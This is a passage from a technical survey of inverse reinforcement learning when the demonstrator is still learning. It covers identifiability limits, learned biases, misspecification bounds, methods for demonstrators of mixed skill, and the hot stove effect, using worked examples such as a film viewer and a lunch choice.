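Learners might seem to escape the theorem, since the observer sees a series of policies and not just one. They don't. Let a learning rule $L$ take a reward function and everything the learner has experienced up to round $t$, written $h_t$, and return her next policy. Suppose the observer has seen the policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_T$. Now define a rule

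$$L'(R, h_t) = \pi_{t+1} \quad \text{for every } R \text{ and every } h_t.$$

A learner with this rule goes through exactly the observed policies whatever her reward is, so the whole sequence fits any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cover this case in a footnote. If the state includes the entire history, a person who changes with experience follows a single fixed policy, so their theorem applies to her directly.

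We also cannot infer her reward from the direction of her changes alone, because a learner who climbs towards higher values of $R$ takes the same steps as one who slides towards lower values of $-R$. The gradient method LOGEL excludes the second learner by requiring a positive learning rate, T-REX excludes her by ranking later behaviour above earlier behaviour, and the no-regret property also excludes her. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as doing well and observation cannot establish them.

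A plausible bias can create the same difficulty without a contrived rule. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users who learn by Thompson sampling but see their experiences through a permanent filter. With confirmation bias, the filter depends on what the user already believes. It can trap the user in a false belief, making regret grow linearly with time instead of logarithmically. For fixed filters, the paper proves that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another, so an observer who sees only actions can never tell them apart.

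Inference is easier if the observer can intervene. A block of rounds with zero reward is enough to identify confirmation bias, probably because the zeros contradict a favourable belief, and a user who discounts contrary evidence will hold on to that belief for longer than a Bayesian would. Similarly, in the restaurant example, telling the woman about B revealed more than watching her go to A.

### Learning the biases from data

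Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest normative assumptions may still be enough to infer preferences. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. The first also assumes that the observer knows the person's reward on some tasks. It trains a neural network to imitate her planning on those tasks, then searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce her behaviour on the others. The second doesn't require any known rewards, but assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together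 until they fit her behaviour.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids. Some were optimal, and others were naive, sophisticated or short-sighted, or were overconfident or underconfident about the outcome of their moves. Each type came with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows the reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

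| Demonstrator | Observer assumes optimal | Observer assumes Boltzmann | Biases learned, some rewards known | Biases learned, near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

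Learning the biases worked better on average than either fixed assumption, mainly because it avoided the worst failures. When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start, the second method's score dropped to 2.6 percent, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Good predictions are poor evidence that an observer has found the right reward. Without the near-optimal start, the method predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids better than any other (72 percent of them), although its reward was nearly useless. An exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality predicted only 26 percent of the moves, yet its reward earned 98 percent of the maximum.

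Shah and colleagues took the 98 percent as a sign that the benefit of learning the biases is small compared with the loss from using an imprecise neural network as the planner. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise, on whom the exact planner averaged 96 percent. On noisy demonstrators it averaged 48 percent and both learning methods did far better, which shows that a precise planner can do worse than a rough one when it models the person wrongly.

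These tests used only simulated, fixed biases. The assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks is also doubtful for a learner, who may plan differently on the hundredth task than on the first. Her learning rule might still stay the same across tasks, but the observer would then have to learn that rule from examples of people learning to pursue known rewards.

### Other kinds of evidence

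Reddy and colleagues use known rewards for the same reason, and economists who estimate beliefs and preferences together also rely on outside information. Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls a bet. Either she wants his money and thinks her cards are better, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confident manner that he will win. She makes the same call in both cases, but examining the algorithm behind it would show whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. To do this, one must know what the parts of the algorithm represent, which is hard to work out for a program and harder for a brain.

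A more practical approach is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and a reward function fitted to their choices guides further training. The usual method assumes the same $\beta$ for every comparison. The paper lowers $\beta$ for comparisons where a cognitive bias is likely, so that those choices have less influence on the inferred reward. For a learner, $\beta$ could similarly start low and rise with experience. This would reduce the error caused by the viewer's early choices of comedies, but it would not turn those choices into evidence of a preference for thrillers, as a correct model of her ignorance might.

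### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model does. Skalse and Abate asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) how a person can deviate from the standard models before the observer draws false conclusions. Their later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the size of the error, using a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and at most 1.

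Some mistakes, such as using the Boltzmann formula with the wrong $\beta$, are harmless because the observer still ranks all policies correctly. But if the observed policy differs even slightly from what the formula predicts, no distance below 1 is guaranteed, and the same is true of every other continuous behavioural model. One reason is that people can be nearly indifferent. A viewer who picks comedies over dramas 50.1 percent of the time has almost the same policy as one who picks them 49.9 percent of the time, but the opposite preference. Confusing the two counts as a serious error under this distance, which ignores the strength of preferences, although neither viewer would lose much if a recommender did so. The theorem is therefore less worrying for an observer who only wants to avoid large losses.

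Skalse and Abate's result about discounting is harder to dismiss. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, no distance below 0.5 is guaranteed. For example, the viewer values the two-part thriller 2.6 above the comedy. Her true rewards are 2 for the comedy, 1 for the pilot, 4 for the finale and 0 for switching off. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 can explain her behaviour perfectly with rewards of 2, −363.04, 404 and 400 instead. With the true factor of 0.90, those rewards make the thriller worth 1.44 less than the comedy, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the preference the observer infers.

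The example works only because the inferred rewards are so large. An observer who knows that no part of the evening is worth more than 5 or less than −5 would misjudge the difference by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the possible rewards as a way around their theorems, provided the true reward is not excluded. They prove a similar result for observers who are slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to. That result applies to the crashing pilot, because the observer can only estimate how the pilot thinks the physics works.

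### Knowing the bias is not always enough

Even a correct model of someone's impatience may not be enough to determine her preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30, and going home 0. If a reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $1/(1+t)$, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and she would rather go home. A naive person doesn't foresee this and buys a membership she won't use, while a sophisticated person foresees it and never buys one. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who buys the membership and exercises as planned.

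Even an observer who knows that she is naive, knows her discounting exactly and has unlimited data on her choices, including the noise in them, could not distinguish the rewards above from a second set in which buying gives 1, exercising −1.5 and the results 1. Under both sets, buying at the start looks 1 better to her than going home, and exercising after that looks 1 worse than going home. Under the first set, she is a procrastinator who, if she weighed all rewards equally, would gain 14 by exercising after she has paid. Under the second, she likes having a membership and would lose 0.5 by using it. A helpful friend would therefore encourage her to exercise only if the first set were hers.

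Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps. The data almost never determine what the person would do if she discounted differently, unless the two ways of discounting treat the next step alike. The method of Evans and colleagues faces the same problem because it is meant to reveal what someone would choose if she were not tempted. They consider a limited range of rewards and use three walks by the same person. These choices narrow down the answer, so some of the model's results must come from them and not from the behaviour.

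### When a nearby reward is enough

Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. An imperfect model of what someone does not know can therefore be better than none, even though the theorems give no worst-case guarantee.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this hope holds for certain experts. It requires that the expert's behaviour in every environment under study fits some reward close to her true one. She may be slightly mistaken about the goal, for instance, or more erratic than the observer assumes. The inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the expert herself does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This agrees with Skalse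 and Abate's earlier proof that an observer who uses the Boltzmann formula can tolerate exactly those people who behave as if they had a reward close to their true one.

Beginners usually do not meet this condition. The viewer's first ten films fit only a reward that wrongly ranks comedies above thrillers, and she had to watch forty before her record fit a reward close to the true one. A guarantee for slightly mistaken experts therefore applies to her only after she has done most of her learning.

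## Whether a learner reveals more or less than an expert

If an observer can trust the viewer's choices only after she has done most of her learning, the obvious remedy is to let people practise, start recording once they are good at the task, and treat their remaining mistakes as noise. Researchers who collect human data often do this. Contractors who judged clips of Atari play for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) first had to play the game for five minutes. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), Li, Cui and Sadigh let twelve students practise controlling a robot arm until they felt confident before asking for demonstrations that counted.

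Letting people practise before recording them takes little effort, requires no theory of how people learn, and lets the observer use any standard IRL method, but it is hard to know when they have finished learning. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. Their completion time with the robot improved by 27 seconds per trial and had not levelled off by the fourth and last trial. The nine surgeons and residents among them had stopped improving by hand but still improved steeply with the robot. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) gave three novices a short introduction to a humanoid robot and then recorded 30 attempts at each task. One novice, who received feedback after every attempt, was still getting faster and making fewer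 errors during the recordings. With three people this is only an illustration, but it suggests that people can still be learning when they are recorded after a short practice session.

Waiting for someone's choices to settle does not solve the problem either, because people can stop trying new options before they have tried them all. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 people choose repeatedly among imaginary fruits, starting from rough guesses of what each was worth. Among those who played 20 rounds, three quarters tried nothing new in the last five, yet only half had tried everything by the end. Similarly, by the end of a practice period, a viewer may have discovered thrillers or given up on them.

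### Treating mistakes as differences in skill

If some mistakes survive practice, the observer can still try to work out who makes them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called IRLEED for data from several people of unknown skill. They assume that everyone shares a true reward $r$, but that person $i$ pursues a distorted version $r + \epsilon_i$ and chooses according to

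$$\pi_i(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big).$$

The bias $\epsilon_i$ describes what the person gets wrong about the goal, and $\beta_i$ describes how reliably she acts on her beliefs. IRLEED searches for the shared reward, biases and reliabilities that together make everyone's behaviour most probable. People with a high $\beta_i$ have more influence when it adjusts the shared reward.

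Ordinary IRL on the pooled data produces a policy that is only as good as the average demonstrator. In a simulated grid world with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies scored 30.3 percent higher on average across 121 combinations of bias and reliability. Beliaev and Pedarsani also mixed recordings of human Atari players with those of a trained program. On this mixture, IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for a standard method. All methods did badly on the human recordings alone because their frame rate and colours did not match the simulator, so the test provides little evidence about human skill. IRLEED is also not guaranteed to find the true reward. A shared reward of zero, with all behaviour attributed to individual bias, fits the data just as well, and only a penalty on large biases rules it out.

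IRLEED assumes that each person's policy is fixed. To get around this, an observer could treat each period of a learner's record as a separate demonstrator, but the viewer's forty films suggest that this would work poorly. With $\beta = 5$ in both periods, the reward inferred from her first ten films is 0.36 higher for comedies than for thrillers, and the reward inferred from her last thirty is 0.52 lower. If the penalty on the biases is light and equal for both periods, the best shared reward is halfway between these estimates, with comedies only 0.08 below thrillers. Pooling the forty films puts comedies 0.25 below, which is closer to the true 0.3. Averaging over people helps when they err in different directions, but the viewer's early mistakes all come from not knowing thrillers.

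### Declaring how bad the demonstrator can be

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of mistakes. The observer only declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible policy, and keeps every reward $r$ for which

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

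where $J_r(\pi)$ is what policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. Each new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that adding weaker experts of known quality to an optimal one can shrink the set considerably. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimal one is unnecessary if the others are close enough to optimal between them, or if their behaviour covers enough of the environment.

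This method can be applied to a learner, whose early mistakes might help the observer. Suppose the observer knows that the viewer lost at most 0.05 per film over her last thirty films, 90 percent of which were thrillers. Comedies then cannot be better than thrillers by more than about 0.06, since she would have lost too much by watching so few of them. But they could be worse by as much as 0.75, because she hardly watched any. Suppose the observer also knows that she lost at most 0.3 per film over her first ten films, six of which were comedies. If comedies were worse than thrillers by more than 0.5, she would have lost more than that. Her early record therefore lowers the limit on how much worse comedies could be from 0.75 to 0.5, although on its own it would have misled a naive observer about which genre she prefers.

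In a 20-by-20 grid world with 20 shortcuts, Kim and colleagues used demonstrators who each knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to all the data, it barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550. They also fine-tuned a small language model on data from demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools and got the other four wrong. With demonstrators for all five tools, the trained model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

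The result depends heavily on the declared limits, however. If the observer had set the limit on the viewer's early loss at 0.2 per film, the set would have excluded the true reward, because she actually lost 0.3. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually. For a learner, the limit also has to shrink over time, and choosing how fast means assuming something about how she learns.

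### Apples and bananas

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) asked whether a learner could reveal more than an expert if the observer modelled the learning correctly. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action A usually leads to an apple and action B to a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits are switched. The observer watches the agent choose twice and tries to infer which fruit it prefers.

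Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. An expert who likes apples knows the odds. If the actions are reliable ($\epsilon = 0$), it chooses A 88 percent of the time. If $\epsilon = 0.4$, A is only slightly better, and the expert chooses it 60 percent of the time. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, both actions are equally good, so the expert's choices reveal nothing.

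The learner starts with an estimate of zero for both actions and chooses at random, so its first choice reveals nothing about its taste. Suppose it gets an apple and sets its estimate for that action to the value of the apple. It then repeats the action with probability 0.73 if it likes apples and 0.27 if it prefers bananas. These probabilities don't depend on how reliable the action is, because the learner reacts to the fruit it got. Repeating or changing its choice therefore reveals its taste even when the actions have no influence on the outcome.

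Giles and Chan measure this as mutual information, the average amount by which the observer's uncertainty falls. Settling a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit. In this version of the example, the learner's two choices provide 0.16 bits whatever $\epsilon$ is. The expert's choices provide 0.69 bits when the actions are reliable, 0.06 at $\epsilon = 0.4$ and none at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Whether the learner or the expert is more informative therefore depends on the environment.

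The observer in this example sees which fruit the agent gets, but a film service sees only that the viewer watched a thriller, not whether it was a poor one that gave her a reward of 0.2. This extra uncertainty makes a change in her behaviour weaker evidence about her tastes.

### Simulating a learner for every possible reward

To infer rewards in larger environments, Giles and Chan's observer runs a simulated learner for each candidate reward. Before each recorded attempt at the task, it asks how likely every simulated learner would be to behave as the real one then did, and raises or lowers the probability of that candidate accordingly. It then works out what the real learner would have received under each candidate reward and lets the simulated learners learn from it. In symbols, for a candidate $\theta$ and recorded attempts $\tau_0, \ldots, \tau_n$,

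$$P(\theta \mid \tau_0, \ldots, \tau_n) \propto P_0(\theta) \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(\tau_i \mid \theta, \tau_0, \ldots, \tau_{i-1}).$$

The simulated learners choose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to their current estimates, which start at zero, but they update those estimates differently. Some use Q-learning, while a direct-evaluation learner replaces the estimate of future reward with the total it later received. A third rule, TD($\lambda$), mixes the two, with $\lambda = 0$ giving Q-learning and $\lambda = 1$ giving direct evaluation.

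Giles and Chan built an environment with four states and three actions to make ordinary IRL fail. Its four candidate rewards are shaped versions of one another, so an expert behaves identically under all of them. In ten runs of 500 attempts each, watching the expert never helped the observer identify the true reward. Watching a direct-evaluation learner with $\beta = 5$ raised the probability of the true reward to almost 1.

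Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner's initial estimates can have the same effect as shaping, but Giles and Chan's observer knows that the initial estimates are zero. The experiment shows how much the observer gains from this knowledge, which probably no one would have about a person.

A more ordinary test used a slippery 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two goal squares. Each goal was worth between 0 and 4, which makes 25 possible rewards. Over 150 runs, the Q-learner could reveal more than the expert when $\beta$ was 2, but the expert revealed more when $\beta$ was 10. A more slippery grid made the expert less informative, as in the fruit example, but seemed to make the Q-learner more informative. Giles and Chan suspect this is partly because the Q-learner learned more slowly and changed its behaviour more often.

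They also ran 200 experiments in randomly generated environments with three to six states, recording 200 attempts in each. A single attempt by the Q-learner was less informative than one by the expert, but its attempts together were more informative than the expert's. In most cases the Q-learner overtook the expert within the first 30 attempts. The expert keeps showing what a near-optimal attempt looks like, so after a while the observer gains little from seeing another. Each attempt by the learner gives the observer vaguer information, but about a different experience. In these environments, making the expert more reliable by raising $\beta$ generally made each attempt more informative but reduced what the observer learned overall, because the expert hardly ever showed how it valued the alternatives.

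### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of demonstrator

All of this depends on the observer knowing that it is watching a learner. In the grid world, Giles and Chan also had the observer mistake a Q-learner for an expert, and an expert for a Q-learner. Each of the 25 rewards started with a probability of 4 percent. After 181 attempts, the probability of the true reward was barely higher than that in both cases.

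When the observer wrongly assumed that the Q-learner was an expert, the earliest attempts harmed the inference most, and later attempts became more useful as the Q-learner approached expert behaviour. Giles and Chan see this as a justification for practice periods, and it is the best evidence for them here, because practice periods discard the attempts that are most misleading under a wrong model.

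Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. For a learner with $\lambda = 0.5$, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent whenever it assumed a $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.8. The probability never fell below the initial 4 percent, though the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as ignoring learning. An observer at 20 percent is still far from certain, but the result suggests that a roughly correct learning rule is much better than none.

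This result is encouraging within narrow limits. The true rule and the assumed one always belonged to the same family, the observer always knew $\beta$, and the true reward was always on its list of 25. Every demonstrator was simulated, and a person might learn in a way that no value of $\lambda$ describes. Giles and Chan call for experiments with real people.

### Three measures of error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing the learning rule. After each round $t$, their observer states an estimate $R_t$ of the true reward $R^*$. They measure its error in three ways, written here for a single state:

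$$D_{\text{best}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a^{R_t})\big),$$

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^\beta(R_t)\,\|\,\pi^\beta(R^*)\big),$$

$$D_{\infty} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \big|R^*(a) - R_t(a)\big|.$$

The best-response distance, $D_{\text{best}}$, is the payoff lost by always taking the action $a^{R_t}$ that looks best under the estimate instead of the truly best action $a^*$. This measure is enough for a recommender that only has to suggest one good film. $D_{\text{KL}}$ compares the Boltzmann policies that the estimated and true rewards would produce, so it also depends on the estimated rewards of the other actions. $D_{\infty}$ is the largest error in the reward of any single action.

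The table shows where Abdel Sadek and colleagues could guarantee that the average error per round goes to zero.

| Learner | States | Best action | Boltzmann policy | Every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | One | Proved | Impossible | Impossible |
| No-regret | Several | Proved | Impossible | Impossible |
| Converges to the Boltzmann formula | One | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved |
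| Converges to the Boltzmann formula | Several | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved |

The result for every reward already implies a weaker version of the conjectures for a single state. If each estimated reward is within $d$ of the truth, the action that looks best can be at most $2d$ worse than the best one, and the KL divergence is at most $2\beta d$. It remains open whether some method can keep the total error near $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, even when the learner rarely chooses some of them.

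### Copying the last choice

Finding the best action of a no-regret learner takes almost no effort. After each round, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the learner has just done and 0 to everything else. In the first round it has seen nothing and picks an arbitrary action $b$. With true rewards between 0 and 1, its error is

$$D_{\text{best}} = \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(b)\big) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_{t-1})\big).$$

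The first term is at most 1, and the sum is what the learner itself lost in rounds 1 to $T-1$. So if the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, the observer's error is at most $1 + f(T)$.

The viewer lost 4.0 over her forty films, so a recommender that always suggested the genre she had just watched would have lost at most 5.0, or 0.125 per film. As she settles on thrillers, its average loss goes to zero along with hers. The recommender doesn't need to know which of her choices were mistakes, because it copies each mistake only once and she makes fewer over time.

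When there are several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues copy the learner's last action in each state and give a bound of $|\mathcal S| + f(T)$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. They say that the same proof applies. This is less obvious than with a single state, because copying an action at a different time can lead to states that the learner would not have visited, and they do not discuss this possibility.

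A reward estimate that gives 1 to the last film and 0 to the rest is useful only for picking the favourite. But no other method can guarantee more for every no-regret learner, because some of them always make the same choice. If the viewer only ever watches thrillers, thrillers may be worth 1 to her and the other two genres 0, or all three may be worth 1/3. These two rewards differ by 2/3 on thrillers, so any estimate is off by at least 1/3 for one of them, and the total error for at least one grows in proportion to $T$. The two rewards also imply different Boltzmann policies, which is why the middle column of the table fails as well.

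### Working backwards from averages

For a learner who converges to the Boltzmann formula, the observer works backwards from how often she chose each option. If $p_t(a)$ is the fraction of earlier rounds in which she chose $a$, the averaging estimator is

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'} \ln p_t(a')\Big) + \frac{\sigma}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets the sum of the rewards. For the viewer, let $\beta = 5$ and $\sigma = 1.7$, the sum of her true rewards.

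| | Thrillers | Comedies | Dramas |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate after 10 films | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Estimate after 40 films | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The second estimate is very good, but partly by luck. A viewer who knew her tastes exactly and chose by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 5$ would watch thrillers 74 percent of the time. This viewer watched them 90 percent of the time over her last thirty films, and her early comedies happened to bring the average down to 70 percent. If she continued at 90 percent, the estimate for thrillers would gradually rise to 0.96.

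Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error by separating two causes. One is that the observer estimates her probabilities from a limited number of choices. The other is that she chose on the basis of imperfect estimates of her own. If her errors over the first $t$ rounds add up to at most $f(t)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_a |R_t(a) - R^*(a)| \le \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2|\mathcal A|(T-1)/\delta\big)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right)$$

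in every round once she has tried every option. Adding this up over the rounds gives the guarantee in the table. Here $\kappa_t$ is the probability of the rarest choice, taken from either her record or her eventual policy, whichever is smaller. Dividing by it makes the bound large when she almost never chooses something. With several states there is a similar bound, in which errors in rarely visited states count for less.

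The bound is loose for a record of realistic length. With three genres, $\beta = 5$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\kappa_t = 0.1$ and $f(t) = \sqrt t$, it is about 0.31 after 10,000 films, which is larger than the true gap between thrillers and comedies. It is much looser for a viewer who seldom makes mistakes. At $\beta = 20$, she would eventually choose dramas about once in 3,000 films, and the part of the bound that comes from counting would be about 75 times as large.

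The observer's accuracy also requires the viewer to keep losing reward. With $\beta = 5$, even after learning her tastes perfectly, she would still watch comedies and dramas about a quarter of the time and lose 0.09 per film for as long as she continued. She would therefore not be a no-regret learner. The two halves of the table describe different viewers, so an observer cannot assume that the guarantees from both halves hold for the same one.

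### When the beginner's record is worth keeping

Giles and Chan find that a learner can reveal more than an expert, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a learner may reveal nothing beyond her favourite action. Both can be right because their observers know different things. If an observer knows only that the viewer who watches forty thrillers in a row has no regret, it can't rule out that she likes all genres equally. But if it knows that she started with equal estimates and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, an indifferent viewer would produce this record only about once in 12 billion billion attempts, so the record is overwhelming evidence that she is not indifferent.

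Knowing the rule helps only if the learner tries inferior options in a way that depends on their value. Guo and colleagues' lower bound for bandits depends on how often the learner tries these options, so she easily reveals more about them than an optimal expert, who never tries them. Giles and Chan compared their learners with a noisy expert, who keeps making informative mistakes and is therefore harder to surpass. Their results for $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 10$ show that either the learner or the noisy expert can reveal more.

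Whether to discard the practice period depends on what the observer wants to know. If it needs only the viewer's favourite genre, dropping her first ten films removes the misleading part of the record and loses nothing it needs, as long as she has found her favourite by then. But those ten films include nine of the twelve comedies and dramas she watched. Without them, the observer has only two comedies and one drama from which to predict her choices if the thrillers disappeared. An observer with a good model of her learning should keep the early films. Inverting a single improvement step shows how much even one early change can reveal when the model is right. With a bad model, the early films could leave the observer little better off than guessing, as in Giles and Chan's grid world.

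## When exploration stops too early

Observers who discard a learner's early choices, rank her choices by time or wait for them to converge all rely on her later choices. Those choices mislead them if she stopped trying things before she knew what they were worth, like the viewer who gave up on thrillers after one bad film.

### One bad lunch

A new employee can eat at the canteen or at a food truck. A canteen meal is always worth 4 to her, while a truck meal is worth 1 or 11 with equal chance, depending on who is cooking. The truck is better on average, at 6, but she doesn't know this. She tries each place once and from then on goes wherever her average so far is higher. If the averages are equal, she stays with the truck.

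Half of all such employees start with a 1 at the truck. They never go back, so their average for the truck stays at 1. The other half start with an 11 and return, but bad luck can still drive them away: an 11 followed by three 1s averages 3.5. To find out how many leave in the end, keep a running total of how far the truck's lunches have been above or below 4. Each lunch adds 7 or subtracts 3, and the employee leaves when the total drops below zero. The chance $h(x)$ that she ever leaves, starting from a total of $x$, satisfies

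$$h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(x+7) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(x-3), \qquad h(x) = 1 \text{ for } x < 0,$$

and falls to zero as $x$ grows. The solution has $h(0) \approx 0.60$, so about 60 percent of employees settle at the canteen for good, including a fifth of those whose first truck lunch was an 11.

An agent that always takes what looks best so far is called greedy. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a similar example, with one trial of each arm, as the classic argument for why bandit algorithms need to explore. More trials at the start make the failure less likely, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) that greedy learners can still get stuck on the worse arm when they begin with many samples of both, and that moderate optimism does not prevent it either.

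Giving more weight to recent lunches makes the problem worse in the long run. Suppose the employee starts with an estimate of 6 for the truck and moves it a fifth of the way towards the value of each new lunch, as a Q-learner with a fixed step size would. One bad lunch no longer keeps her away, since her estimate only drops to 5. But six bad lunches in a row bring any estimate below 4, and such a run is certain to happen eventually. Every employee who learns this way therefore stops going to the truck, after at most 126 visits on average, and eats at the canteen from then on.

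### Why bad impressions last

The truck's bad lunches did lasting damage because they stopped the employee from collecting more evidence. A lucky first lunch would not, because she would go back and find out if the truck was worse than it seemed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. They used it to offer another explanation for behaviour usually attributed to risk aversion or resistance to change. A process that repeats successful actions is biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if the learner dislikes neither. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces this bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with bad options.

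The bias can arise even if she samples the option less instead of avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner sampling an option whose true average payoff is zero. She samples it twice, then ten more times if those two payoffs average above zero, and only once more otherwise. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after the ten extra samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after the single one. If the payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, her final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero 59 percent of the time.

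Bayesian learners avoid part of this problem because they take the size of their sample into account. Their beliefs are right on average across all the options they might have met. But Denrell proves that, with normal distributions, most of them still end up with estimates below their prior mean if they sample more after a good first impression. The average stays right because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. An observer who recovers a learner's beliefs perfectly will therefore tend to find that she underestimates whatever she seldom tries.

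### A thousand employees

Suppose an observer watches 1,000 employees after they have settled and finds about 600 at the canteen and 400 at the truck. If the observer assumes each final choice is optimal, it gets 600 people's preferences backwards. If it assumes that the employees all share the same tastes and are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, it infers that the canteen is better by $\ln(600/400) \approx 0.41$, but the truck is actually better by 2. Watching a million employees would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate, because every employee who chooses wrongly chooses the canteen.

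An observer who knows how the employees learn would interpret the same data differently. If someone stays with the truck for good, her average for it gets ever closer to its true value, so the truck must be worth at least 4 to her. Employees who stay at the canteen provide no comparable evidence about the truck. If all employees had the same tastes, the 400 would therefore outweigh the 600, because everyone would eventually have left a truck that averaged only 3. But tastes usually differ. The 400 may be the only people who like the truck, or the 600 may include many who would like it, and the employees' final choices do not distinguish these cases.

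Sharing experiences can make matters worse for the observer. Banihashem and colleagues study customers who each choose once after reading all earlier reviews. If the employees did this and followed the average rating, the whole company would behave like the single employee above. There would be a 60 percent chance that everyone would settle on the canteen, and the observer would then see near-unanimous support for the worse option. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a small fraction of optimists, who judge each option by the top of its plausible range, greatly reduces the expected loss, because they keep reviewing the option that others have dropped.

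### When giving up is optimal

The greedy employee was careless because she ignored the value of finding out more, but a careful planner can also settle on the worse option for good. Rothschild (1974) showed this for a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can choose from a limited set of prices. As *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts, Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. He found that in general she is not. The seller in his model discounts future profits, so what an experiment could reveal may not be worth the money it costs today.

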